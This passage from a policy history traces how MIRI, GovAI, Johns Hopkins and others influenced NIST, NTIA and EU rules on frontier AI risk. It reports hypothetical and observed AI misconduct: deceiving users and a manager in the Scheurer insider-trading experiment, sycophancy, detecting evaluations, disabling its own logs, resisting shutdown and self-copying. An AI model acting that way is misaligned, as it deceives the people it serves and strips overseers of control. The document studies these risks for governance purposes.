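Johns Hopkins had more success with the suggested actions. It objected that the draft's CBRN actions concentrated on keeping dangerous information out of training data. The objection was slightly unfair, since the draft also had an action on handling requests for help with making weapons, but the center had good reason to distrust filtering. The makers of Evo, a model trained on genetic sequences, had left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Less than a month after they released its weights, someone trained it further on data on the shells of a family of viruses that infect humans. These viruses are mostly harmless and useful in gene therapy, but the episode showed how easily outsiders can undo a developer's precaution.

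The final profile covered more of a model's life cycle. NIST suggested that organizations write a test plan before developing "highly capable models", evaluate risky abilities before and after release, and monitor released systems for CBRN problems. The suggested test plan was the closest NIST came to a frontier tier, but NIST did not define "highly capable".

### Misalignment and loss of control

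The draft covered loss of control only briefly. NIST listed misaligned goals and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems" under Human-AI Configuration, as reproduced in Holistic AI's *NIST AI RMF Generative AI Use Case Profiles*, alongside people's tendency to trust machines too much or too little.

In *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024), MIRI proposed giving misalignment its own category. It argued that misalignment needs different tests and remedies from over-reliance, and can arise when no person is interacting with the system. MIRI defined misalignment risks as those that arise when a system's objectives, actions or behaviors do not match "human values, intentions, or expectations". Taken literally, this would include a chatbot that adds up a restaurant bill wrongly. MIRI's longer description is better. In it, these systems act as if they had goals their developers did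 not intend, because people cannot steer them precisely and not because the systems lack ability.

MIRI described two ways this can happen. A system may learn a stand-in for the intended goal that works in training but fails later. For example, a customer-service model trained on customers' ratings may learn to please people instead of helping them, and tell a customer that a refund is coming when it is not. MIRI's own example was sycophancy, in which a model gives users the answers they are likely to want, a fault already documented in leading models. A system may also adopt aims that would help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. MIRI conceded that AI systems in 2024 lacked many of the abilities that would make this seriously dangerous, but worried that later systems might sabotage security software, manipulate users or secretly copy themselves to less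 secure computers.

Under MIRI's most demanding proposed action, a company would have to make an affirmative case that it was safe to continue developing or deploying any system capable of large-scale harm before doing so. The case should "guarantee" that the system would not cause harm. No developer could honestly guarantee that, so a company following the action would have to stop. An evidence-backed argument that the risk is below a stated limit would be a more workable standard, and closer to what MIRI asked for elsewhere in the filing. MIRI also wanted companies to check whether a system could manipulate its own evaluations, whether its operators understood what it was doing, and whether the abilities needed for its intended use already made it too dangerous to build.

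Other groups raised the same subject more briefly. Murray and colleagues proposed adding six risks: loss of control, persuasion and deception, job losses from automation, accidents, election interference, and collective failures such as one biased model rejecting the same applicants at every employer. In a statement a week after the draft appeared, the Center for AI Policy urged NIST to cover "takeover risk", in which AI systems permanently escape human control, and the risks of AI agents generally. It argued that a model able to write an essay can also write a strategic plan, and that agents that copy themselves in minutes and work for a few cents would have large advantages even if they were no cleverer than people. It expected many companies to ignore a voluntary profile and wanted Congress to license the most dangerous systems. It is unclear whether the Center for AI Safety filed comments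 on the draft.

NIST removed misaligned goals and deceptive behavior from the definition of Human-AI Configuration, as MIRI had wanted, but did not create the new category for them, so the final list of risks had less on misalignment than the draft. The final definition covers people who attribute human qualities to AI systems, avoid or over-rely on them, or become emotionally attached to them, all subjects MIRI had said should stay. MIRI's filing probably did not cause the removal. Murray and colleagues had also complained that the entry combined unlike things, and NIST may have judged the removed subjects too speculative.

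Loss of control is not among the profile's twelve risks, though related ideas appear in a few places. In an appendix, NIST mentions "misalignment between systems and users" as something that acceptable-use policies can reduce, which is closer to a user choosing the wrong tool than to a system having the wrong goal. Under Confabulation, it notes that a model could falsely claim to be human, and describes how models can deceive people as an emerging area of study. "Autonomous agents" appear in a list of security threats. In the action on test plans, NIST has organizations check whether "the model may misuse" CBRN information or hacking abilities. Read literally, this is a test for a dangerous autonomous system, but NIST probably meant misuse by the model's users.

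NIST adopted some of MIRI's suggested actions, often in MIRI's own words. It used one 35-word proposal unchanged except for shortening "Generative AI" to "GAI" in two places.

| MIRI's proposal | Final profile | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Review guardrails regularly, especially "in novel circumstances", and revisit why the system first seemed safe | Measure 2.5 | Abbreviation only |
| Set up warnings for when a system enters a new domain, for example by gaining new capabilities | Map 4.1 | Example removed |
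| Make sure that people can deactivate systems "even in the face of strong incentives to the contrary" | Govern 1.7 | Incentives removed |
| Check that "security and safety measures" still work | Measure 2.7 | "And safety" removed |
| Test the system "for its ability to circumvent security and safety measures" | Measure 2.6: test its "vulnerabilities to possible circumvention of safety measures" | The threat is no longer the system |

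In the final row, NIST's wording reverses MIRI's meaning. If an AI agent managed a company's servers, testers following MIRI's wording would check whether the agent might turn off the logs of its own actions. Testers following NIST's would check whether an outsider could trick the agent into ignoring its rules. Both tests are worthwhile, but an agent could pass NIST's and still disable the logs.

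The deactivation protocol lost its most useful part, which covered systems that bring in revenue or that customers depend on. MIRI was concerned that the owners of these systems would hesitate to switch them off even when safety required it.

### Plans to halt

The final profile has more on stopping dangerous work than the draft did. Murray and colleagues had quoted a draft action on reconsidering risk tolerances in light of broad problems, such as immature safety cultures and effects on elections. In the final version, NIST added "unacceptable negative risk" to that action, with three examples from the stop-work sentence in the AI RMF. NIST copied two of them, imminent impacts and severe harms that are already happening, but changed the third from "catastrophic risks are present" to "large-scale risks could occur".

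"Could occur" is an easier condition to meet than "are present", so the new wording would require a cautious company to act earlier. But "large-scale" is vaguer and might describe a wave of copyright claims, and it replaced "catastrophic", the word that safety groups had worked to restore in 2022. NIST also made the examples reasons to reevaluate risk tolerances, whereas in the AI RMF they were reasons to stop.

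The next action is for organizations to devise "a plan to halt development or deployment" of a system that poses unacceptable negative risk. This is probably new, since Murray and colleagues had found pausing addressed only in a draft action on "go/no-go" thresholds. It is in the list of actions, unlike the AI RMF's sentence. However, a company could comply with a plan that names the person who would shut down a training run but doesn't specify any test result that would require a shutdown.

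GovAI's researchers had asked NIST to give more prominence to thresholds, both for the abilities at which a developer would pause and for the levels of risk it would accept. NIST moved its suggested action on thresholds from the part of the Govern function on testing and incidents to the part on risk tolerance, and tagged it as relevant to CBRN risks, but set no thresholds itself. Elsewhere it suggested that organizations mitigate, transfer or avoid any risk above their tolerance. This improved on the AI RMF's general list of options, which also includes accepting a risk, though NIST kept transfer as an option.

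GovAI also asked for a board committee on AI risk, a chief risk officer, a central risk team and an internal audit function. NIST adopted none of these. The draft had mentioned internal audits, but the closest action in the final version refers to "internal evaluation". NIST also changed "independent external audits" to "independent external evaluations". An evaluation tests what a model can do, while an audit checks whether the company follows its own rules. GovAI had wanted outsiders to check the rules as well as the model. In February, FLI had asked for outside testers with access to the exact model a company meant to release, and for NIST to set criteria for their independence. The profile does not set these criteria.

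The researchers had more success on whistleblowers. In the draft, NIST only suggested adding AI to companies' existing whistleblower policies. In the final profile, it suggested protecting people who report, on reasonable belief, that their organization is breaking the law, has caused harm or poses a "specific and empirically well-substantiated" risk to public safety. That standard would exclude some of the people who most need protection. An engineer who reports that a company skipped its tests for dangerous abilities cannot substantiate the risk, because the company never collected the evidence.

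NIST added almost exactly the words GovAI had proposed on staged release, including "leveraging a staged release approach", and linked to a 2023 paper on the subject by Irene Solaiman that GovAI had recommended. The Berkeley group had wanted staged release to be a condition for publishing model weights, but NIST presented it as one approach to consider.

| Request | Who made it | Final profile |
|---|---|---|
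| Red lines set by NIST | FLI | Declined |
| Guidance for military and national security uses | FLI | Declined |
| Staged release | Berkeley, GovAI | Adopted as an option |
| Rename "CBRN Information" | Johns Hopkins | Partly adopted |
| Separate entries for the four CBRN hazards | Johns Hopkins | Declined |
| CBRN safeguards beyond training data | Johns Hopkins | Adopted |
| A misalignment category | MIRI | Declined, and the draft's mention removed |
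| An affirmative case for safety | MIRI | Declined |
| Protocols for deactivating systems | MIRI | Partly adopted |
| Loss of control as a risk | GovAI, Center for AI Policy | Declined |
| Capability and risk thresholds | GovAI | Partly adopted: companies set their own |
| Dedicated protection for whistleblowers | GovAI | Partly adopted |

### How much evidence a risk needs

NIST wrote that the profile does not consider speculative risks that might arise in more advanced systems because it focuses on risks with "an existing empirical evidence base".

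There is a good case for this rule. Most users of the profile are not building the most powerful models. A hospital that uses a chatbot to summarize patient records needs to know that it may invent a diagnosis, but would gain nothing from testing it for a tendency to avoid shutdown. Many of the harms on the list were already hurting people in 2024, as the Berkeley group's figures on deepfakes suggest, and a small company that spends time on hypothetical disasters has less time to address these harms. Requiring evidence also keeps a government list from growing to include every risk that its most active commenters fear.

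NIST did not apply the rule consistently. It begins its description of the CBRN risk with "In the future" and says that some of the abilities it describes are beyond existing tools. NIST also cited studies which found that language models gave minimal help beyond a search engine in planning a biological attack. If a lack of evidence were enough to exclude a risk, CBRN should have been among the first risks NIST left out. NIST was right to include it because the possible harm is so large, but the same reasoning applies to loss of control.

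The safety groups also questioned how much the negative studies showed. *NIST seeks comments on draft AI guidance documents*, a post on an online forum, pointed out that the RAND study NIST relied on had tested a model offered through its developer's own service. Its results were therefore weak evidence about models with public weights, where users can remove the safeguards. Johns Hopkins noted that the studies were small and that none had tested a model deliberately trained on virology. In one study by OpenAI, experts with access to GPT-4 scored higher on all five measures of planning a biological attack, though the improvement was not statistically significant. If the model had made no difference and the measures were independent, all five would rise by chance about 3 percent of the time. But the measures were not independent, because the same people produced all five scores, so the true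 probability is higher. The study was too small to show whether GPT-4 helped.

Johns Hopkins wanted NIST to encourage organizations to plan for a "reasonable probability" that open models would one day give meaningful help to someone designing a biological weapon. This is a more modest request than asking NIST to accept that open models already did. It also suits a document that companies will use for years, since a profile covering only the abilities of 2024 models would become outdated as newer models are released.

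MIRI replied similarly on misalignment, admitting that the risks "may seem speculative" but noting that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all monitoring for them. The monitoring is decent evidence that informed people took the problem seriously, though it does not show that misalignment will happen.

There was better evidence for deception. One of the papers GovAI recommended to NIST was a 2023 experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, who had GPT-4 play a stock trader in a simulation. The model acted on an illegal insider tip and then hid the reason for the trade from its manager. The setting was artificial and the researchers had put the model under pressure, so the experiment did not show how often this would happen in ordinary use. But the studies of biological attacks were artificial too, and NIST used them to describe a risk it kept. NIST's evidence rule might justify leaving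 takeover off the list in 2024. It is harder to see how the rule justified deleting deceptive behavior, which researchers had already observed.

MIRI also asked NIST to warn companies against assuming that a risk is small because it is difficult to measure, and to have them judge whether it is safe to continue when they cannot measure a risk. In the final profile, NIST suggested that organizations document such risks and explain why they could not measure them. It did not adopt MIRI's proposal that they judge whether it is safe to continue.

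## Open model weights and dual-use models

NIST wrote the Generative AI Profile for everyone who builds or uses generative AI, from hospitals to OpenAI. Safety groups had a better chance of winning a frontier tier in documents that covered only the most powerful models, and three consultations between 2023 and 2025 gave them that chance. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, held two of them, the first on how to hold AI developers accountable and the second on whether developers should be free to publish the weights of powerful models. The third was on NIST's guidelines for preventing misuse.

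### Licenses and audits

NTIA's 2023 request for comment on AI accountability had 34 questions and drew more than 1,400 responses. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) supported licenses for frontier systems. Under the proposals of the time, only the developers of a few models such as GPT-4 would have needed a license, so startups could have carried on as before. Licensing was meant to reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, since a company that spends three months on safety tests loses less ground if its rivals have to do the same. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had also told the Senate that he wanted a licensing agency. His support is weaker evidence for licensing than it may seem, because a license that few companies can get protects the ones that already have it.

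GovAI focused on audits. Its *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (Thornton, Schuett et al., 2023) calls for outside auditors to test foundation models for dangerous capabilities, alignment and truthfulness. A developer would not have sole control over who audited it, what they examined or whether the results became public. Several auditors might examine the same company so that others could compare their findings, which would give each auditor a reason to be thorough. GovAI thought audit results could one day lead to a pause in a training run.

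Thornton and colleagues acknowledged that few people were qualified to do this work and that nobody had agreed on what tests a model should have to pass. They also noted that an auditor who fails to make a model misbehave has learned only a little, because someone else may succeed.

GovAI's *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the White House science office, defined "frontier AI models" as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely harm public safety. This definition covers the right models, but a developer has to test a model to know whether it qualifies. Computing power is a cruder measure, but the developer knows it before training starts. Most proposals for a frontier tier have to choose one of these measures or use computing power to decide which models to test. GovAI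 also argued that spreading the benefits of AI widely did not require frontier developers to publish their models. NTIA's next consultation was about whether developers should publish them.

### MIRI's case for acting early

President Biden's 2023 executive order directed the Commerce Department to consult the public about dual-use foundation models with widely available weights, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) did so in February 2024. Once weights are public, the developer cannot monitor users or stop them from removing its safeguards.

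MIRI (2024) conceded that the models of early 2024 probably could not cause a catastrophe and that public weights helped outside researchers study safety. But it wanted NTIA to set a precedent for later models that developers should publish weights only if they can be confident that doing so would not cause significant harm.

The argument for setting the rule early is that published weights cannot be recalled, and a model that seemed harmless on release may become dangerous later. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, or rule out an ability afterwards, because users keep finding better prompts and tools. A government that waits for proof of danger may therefore not get it until the model is already on thousands of computers.

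MIRI also estimated how long a government would have before open models matched current closed ones. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and the French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, which seemed about as capable, 21 months later, in December 2023. Based on that gap, MIRI expected open models to match the best closed models of 2024 by early 2026. MIRI called the estimate naive, and one pair of models is weak evidence for a trend.

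The rule's weak point is the word "confident". For misuse, MIRI described a test that a model would pass if an evaluator tried every available technique to get its help with a dangerous task and failed. But MIRI warned that someone might discover a better technique after release. It had no adequate test for models that might cause harm on their own, since a model that detects an evaluation may behave differently. It cited Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as an early example of a model detecting one. Applied strictly, the rule would keep the weights of every very capable model private until the science of testing improved a lot. I suspect MIRI would have accepted that, but most of the other commenters would not.

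MIRI wanted computing thresholds to fall over time. Biden's order used a cutoff of 10²⁶ operations, and MIRI estimated that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given ability about every eight months. After two years, or three halvings, a developer could match a model at the cutoff with

10²⁶ × (1/2)³ = 1.25 × 10²⁵

operations, an eighth of the original amount. A fixed cutoff would miss that developer entirely. MIRI proposed letting a regulator change the threshold quickly and base it on forecasts. It admitted that a sudden breakthrough could defeat any threshold of this kind, and would have preferred a direct measure of dangerous abilities if a good one existed.

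### NTIA's decision to monitor

NTIA received 332 comments on open weights, many of which opposed restrictions. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, compared open models to encryption, another technology with both good and bad uses. It argued that restrictions would not reduce the risk but would slow innovation and make the United States less competitive.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) recommended against restricting open weights for the time being. The agency found too little evidence to conclude that restrictions were warranted, or that they never would be. A ban would also have cut off much of the research that could settle the question, and developers in other countries could have published their weights anyway. Some commenters thought a ban might violate the First Amendment.

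NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds and act if a model crossed one. For each risk, officials would choose warning signs, set a threshold for each and list possible responses. An appendix gives an example for the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon. The possible responses in that example are restricting models (including their weights), restricting materials, and controlling how customers retrain closed models on sensitive data.

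| Where the materials come from | Average person can build it | Hobbyist or graduate can | Master's degree needed | Doctorate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet search | Any of the three | Any of the three | Any of the three | Materials or retraining |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Do nothing |
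| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

NTIA presented the grid only as an illustration, but it is a good model of a capability threshold because it depends on what a person can do with the system, not on its size. NTIA had good reason to distrust size, since Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the older 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks, although only the older model was large enough to meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model.

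The plan depends on what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and open models catching up. If a closed model first helps hobbyists build a weapon in January and open models can do the same by October, an agency that needs 18 months to write a rule would finish nine months too late. NTIA conceded that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of the risks. It also conceded MIRI's main argument, that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after someone had released the dangerous model. Monitoring closed models would partly address this problem, and NTIA recommended requiring audits of some of them where the government had the authority. GovAI had asked for outside audits a year earlier.

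NTIA set aside the risk that AI systems would evade human control, calling it "as-yet speculative" in an endnote because AI agents could not yet carry out complex tasks independently. This reason depended on how capable agents were in 2024, and the report gave no threshold for when it would stop applying.

### The dispute over marginal risk

NTIA limited its analysis to marginal risk, the risk that open weights add beyond that of closed models or other existing technology. Stanford HAI (2024) had asked for this measure in a published response, which used search engines as one point of comparison. According to NTIA, commenters generally agreed with the approach.

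NTIA counted a risk only if it was greater with public weights than with private ones, and greater than the risk from smaller AI models or from technology without AI. The risk also had to come from future models and go beyond that from models whose weights were already public. If open and closed models were equally likely to give bad medical advice, that risk would not count.

If a library book gives the same instructions as a chatbot, restricting the chatbot prevents very little. A government that doesn't compare a model with existing sources of information could ban it for dangers that have existed for decades.

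Total risk can grow even if each model adds little, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose 10 percent of novices can complete some dangerous task with a search engine, and each new open model raises the rate by 3 points. Each developer truthfully reports a marginal risk of 3 points, under a limit of 5. After five models the rate is 25 percent, and no developer has exceeded the limit. Each release is defensible on its own, since withholding the fifth model would leave the fourth available. NTIA recognized part of this problem and wrote that equally unsafe models already in circulation did not make it wise to publish another. Developers could avoid the problem by also reporting how much their model adds to what people could do before AI.

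The two sides also disagreed about the burden of proof. MIRI wanted developers to be confident that a release was safe, while NTIA thought that restrictions on access should require "significant evidence of risk". When nobody has run a good test, MIRI's rule keeps the weights private and NTIA's allows their release. Few tests existed, and Johns Hopkins, for example, knew of no public study of whether the large biological models of 2024 made misuse any easier.

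### The July 2024 guidelines on misuse

NIST published a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), usually called NIST AI 800-1, in the same month as NTIA's report. The AI Safety Institute, a NIST unit that the Trump administration later renamed, wrote the guidelines to carry out Biden's order. They are mainly for the companies that first develop dual-use foundation models. They were the nearest NIST had come to a frontier tier, though they were voluntary. Because they used the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, they covered a dangerous model even if the company added filters to it.

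NIST set seven objectives:

1. Anticipate how people could misuse the model.
2. Plan how to manage the risk.
3. Prevent theft of the model.
4. Measure the risk.
5. Make sure the risk is under control before release.
6. Watch for misuse afterwards and respond to it.
7. Tell the public how the company manages misuse.

For example, a company planning a new model might worry about criminals who attack hospitals. Before training, it describes how gangs with little technical skill could use the model to find weaknesses in a hospital's network and lock its records. It then estimates how much the model would help, compared with tools the gangs already have. If there are 200 attempts a year and the company expects the model to raise the success rate from 5 to 8 percent, successful attacks would rise from 10 to 16 a year.

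The company also has to decide what level of risk it considers unacceptable. NIST gave no figure. Suppose the company will tolerate two extra attacks a year.

The next risk is theft, because a thief would have the model without its filters. If the company puts the chance of theft at 10 percent a year, theft adds 0.6 expected attacks. At 50 percent it would add three, and under the guidelines the company should "adjust or halt further development" until its security improved. The AI RMF also calls for a halt when risks are unacceptable, but NIST left that sentence out of the framework's list of outcomes, while the draft guidelines include a halt among their recommended steps.

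Once the model exists, the company tests its hacking ability and hires independent experts to try to get around its filters. If the filters block 90 percent of the help, ordinary customers add another 0.6 attacks, for a total of about 1.2. The draft also suggests a safety margin. Adding a margin of 0.5 brings the total to 1.7, which is still under the limit of two, so the company can sell access to the model. But if it published the weights, anyone could remove the filters and the full six extra attacks would return. The company would then have to decide whether to modify, delay or cancel the release.

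Every number in this example is a guess, and NIST admitted that testers struggle to imitate real attackers or to infer real harm from test results. Companies could also easily move the limit, because NIST advised them to weigh a model's benefits when setting thresholds and to adjust the thresholds when the expected benefits increased. A company that expected large benefits from publishing the weights could raise its limit from two attacks to seven and publish them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had wanted companies to fix their red lines in advance to prevent this.

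### Misalignment, accidents and agents

In its *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for AI Policy praised the risk thresholds, whistleblower protections and "safe harbors" in NIST's guidelines. Safe harbors are promises not to sue outside researchers who test a model in good faith. The Center accepted that the guidelines covered only misuse, but called misalignment an equally important concern and asked NIST to expand them or write similar ones for misalignment. MIRI had made a comparable request about the Generative AI Profile three months earlier.

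The center could have pointed out that the order's definition of a dual-use model already mentioned evading human control. The guidelines therefore covered models that might escape their operators, but had companies look only for people who might misuse the models. Tests of hacking ability would help with both problems. But people hired to attack a model look for ways to make it obey them, and might not notice if it was hiding what it could do.

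In *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked NIST to explicitly include large biological models, which learn from genetic or protein data instead of ordinary text. Earlier biological models had been too small and specialized to meet the order's definition, but that had changed by June 2024. The largest version of ESM3, a protein model, had 98 billion parameters and was trained on data from 2.78 billion proteins. Its smaller versions had 7 billion parameters or fewer, so the size requirement would exclude them.

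Testing a biological model can itself be dangerous because it could produce a new harmful design, and finding out whether the design works might require a laboratory experiment. Testing a chatbot usually shows whether it will share information that experts already have. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security worried that the guidelines would encourage such laboratory experiments, because developers would feel pressure to confirm their findings. It recommended testing with harmless substitutes and keeping sensitive results secure.

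For the same reason, the center wanted NIST to cover accidents as well as deliberate misuse, or at least to state the limit in the title. NIST had mentioned the exclusion in a footnote. I think the center was right, because a laboratory accident with a new pathogen could kill as many people as an attack, and Biden's order did not restrict the guidelines to deliberate harm.

Princeton CITP (2024), a technology policy center at the university, wanted the guidelines to cover offensive AI agents. A model that can explain a hacking technique is less dangerous than a system that looks for weaknesses, tries to exploit them and adapts when an attempt fails. The center also pointed out that attackers can get much of the benefit of a newer model by running an older one many more times, so testing one model by itself can understate the risk.

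They were less sympathetic to holding models back. They thought many of the best defenses would be at the points where attacks arrive, such as social media platforms and the software that runs critical infrastructure. A developer might give the maintainers of that software early access to a new model so they could fix the software's weaknesses before release. Princeton CITP suggested this kind of cooperation as an alternative to delaying releases that posed little marginal risk. It works well for software, which maintainers can repair in days, but less well for pandemics, because a new vaccine takes much longer to develop.

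SIIA, a trade association for software companies, objected to the draft on other grounds. It wrote that methods for measuring misuse were immature, and wanted NIST to label practices without technical guidance as "aspirational". It also complained that the draft treated all dual-use models alike.

### What changed in January 2025

NIST published a revised draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* on January 15, 2025. In the Federal Register notice, which FR Tracker reproduces, the agency attributed changes to the comments it had received. The revised draft is longer and more practical than the July 2024 version, but its limits are weaker.

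| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Misuse risk | Only the risk a model adds, "the marginal risk" |
| Main planning step | Choose a level of risk the company considers unacceptable | Match the model's expected abilities to safeguards |
| What to document | The company's thresholds | How the company chose its safeguards |
| Release | "Only pursue deployments where misuse risk is adequately managed" | "Adopt appropriate deployment strategies" |
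| If the risk is too high | Modify, delay or cancel the release | Modify or delay it |
| Margin of safety | Between the estimated risk and the company's limit | Between the estimated risk and the expected real-world risk |
| Attack testers | Independent outside experts | Independence is one factor to consider |
| Examples of misuse | Included help with "deception and obfuscation" | Removed |

The largest change is to planning. In the July version, the hospital example depended on the company's limit of two extra attacks. Under the January version, the company could skip the limit and instead decide that a model with strong hacking skills needs certain filters and security measures. A reasonable argument for this is that nobody can measure attacks to within ten, so a limit of two is falsely precise, while engineers can follow a rule like "if the model can do this, add that safeguard." MIRI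 had described the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic in similar terms.

But such a rule also has to cover cases where the safeguards do not work. NIST kept a partial answer, still asking companies to record that the risk of a release was within their own tolerance, and to adjust or halt development if they learned that theft had become more likely. It dropped the option of canceling a release. It also stopped setting the margin of safety below any limit, so the margin could not by itself stop a release.

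Other changes made the guidelines more cautious. NIST suggested that developers consider offering a model through their own service to learn about its effects before publishing the weights. The Berkeley group had recommended the same approach a year earlier. NIST also listed withdrawing a model as a possible response to extreme risk, though a developer can withdraw a model only if it has kept the weights private.

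| Request | Who made it | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on misalignment | Center for AI Policy | Declined |
| Clearer timing for each practice | Center for AI Policy | Adopted |
| Biological models in the definition | Johns Hopkins | Declined: definition unchanged |
| A section on biological models | Johns Hopkins | Partly adopted: an appendix on chemical and biological misuse |
| Accidents, or a clearer title | Johns Hopkins | Declined: the exclusion is still in a footnote |
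| Marginal risk as the test | Princeton | Adopted for the whole document |
| Offensive AI agents | Princeton | Partly adopted: an appendix on cyber misuse |
| Defenses where attacks arrive | Princeton | Partly adopted: roles for platforms, agencies and others |
| An "aspirational" label | SIIA | Partly adopted: a footnote concedes that some objectives may be out of reach |

Princeton may not be the only source of NIST's focus on marginal risk. The July draft already had companies compare their model with tools available to attackers, and NTIA had built its own report around the idea. NIST also took on the problem of the moving baseline when it limited the entire document to marginal risk, because it counted existing models among the tools for comparison.

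The second draft was more detailed and less restrictive than the first, and groups with different aims were pleased with it. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes that matched the center's earlier advice, including more detail on timing. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

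### An unfinished document

President Trump revoked Biden's order five days after NIST released the revised draft. NIST had cited the order as one of several legal grounds, and it kept the consultation open until March 15. Commenters included the Center for AI Policy and the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group.

There is no sign that NIST ever published a final version. A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner 2024) described the guidelines as still active as of August 2025. A developer who wants to follow NIST's advice on misuse has to use the January 2025 draft, and a legislator who wanted to make the guidelines binding would have to cite that draft.

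## Consultations in the European Union and the United Kingdom

NIST's guidelines on misuse are voluntary. The European Union passed a law in 2024 that imposed duties on developers of the most powerful models, then invited outsiders to help write the details. The United Kingdom consulted the public in 2023 on a plan that deliberately avoided new legislation, but a later government promised a law for frontier models.

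### What the AI Act requires

In 2021 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) complained to NIST that the European Commission's proposed AI Act relied too heavily on a system's use to decide whether it was high-risk. Before adopting the Act, the EU added rules for "general-purpose" models that apply whatever their use. While the EU institutions were negotiating the final text, FLI (2023) made recommendations on how to define these models and on third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks a product before its maker may sell it. The final Act does not require this assessment for general-purpose models.

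Under the Act, every developer of such a model must document it and respect copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

Under the EU definition, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because so many people use the model or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The EU presumes that a model has these capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the cutoff in President Biden's order. These rules create a frontier tier with legal force, which US safety groups never got from NIST.

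These duties are brief and do not make clear which risks a developer must assess or how thoroughly. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the Act leaves these details to a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still show in some other way that it complies with the duties. Signing makes dealing with regulators easier, though following the code does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the law.

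### Four working groups and three drafts

The Commission's AI Office, which applies the Act's rules on general-purpose models, appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code in four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the others covered systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies. Hundreds of people from industry, universities and civil society took part, and the drafters received 430 submissions before producing a first draft, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

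Some of the experts who drafted the code had ties to the groups that had written to NIST. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who signed FLI's 2023 letter calling for a pause, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Markus Anderljung, who wrote GovAI's 2022 comments to NIST with Jonas Schuett, was a vice-chair of the governance group. No safety group had a comparable role at NIST, where it could comment on a text but not draft it. The experts' role also makes influence harder to judge, since an idea could enter the code through a drafter without anyone submitting it.

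The drafters published their first draft on November 14, 2024, the second on December 19 and the third on March 11, 2025. Commenters had 19 days to respond to the third draft, until March 30, according to *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025) by BEUC, a European consumer organization. The drafters had planned to finish by May 2 but published the final code on July 10.

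Comparing drafts is a weaker method here than it was for NIST. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warns that where a passage had not changed, "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet." Participants also sent their comments to the AI Office rather than to a public docket, so outsiders mostly know of the requests that groups chose to publish.

Safety groups such as FLI, GovAI and SaferAI wanted the code to list catastrophic risks that every developer of a systemic-risk model had to assess, to require testing by outside evaluators, and to set thresholds at which work must stop. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that grades AI companies on their risk management, published a detailed version of the thresholds in February 2025. A company would first state how much harm it was prepared to risk. It would then work out which test results would show that a model was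 approaching that level, and how good its safeguards would have to be by then. If the model reached those results before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development.

### Which risks made the list

The drafters included loss of control and CBRN risks from the beginning. Most of the argument was about what else belonged beside them.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
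|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Listed | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Listed | Required | Required |
| Cyberattacks | Listed | Required | Required |
| Large-scale manipulation | Listed | Required | Required |
| AI that automates AI research | Listed | No separate entry | Mentioned under loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Optional | An example to consider |

The final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes it lists include misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking, and AI that creates or improves other AI without human direction. A year earlier, NIST had deleted misaligned goals and deceptive behavior from its Generative AI Profile. The chapter's CBRN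 entry covers "attacks or accidents", whereas Johns Hopkins had failed to persuade NIST to include accidents in its misuse guidelines.

NIST and the EU differed partly because they applied different tests. NIST considered whether there was already evidence for a risk, so it included bias and excluded loss of control. The EU's legal definition depends on whether a risk is specific to the most advanced models. This favors including loss of control and counts against bias, since a small hiring program can discriminate as badly as a large one.

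Groups concerned with fundamental rights objected strongly. After both the first and second drafts, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a Washington research and advocacy group, asked the drafters to name "fundamental rights violations at scale" as a systemic risk. The third draft instead moved these risks to an optional list, so developers could decide whether to look for them. CAIDP told the AI Office that the requirements now "move further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act".

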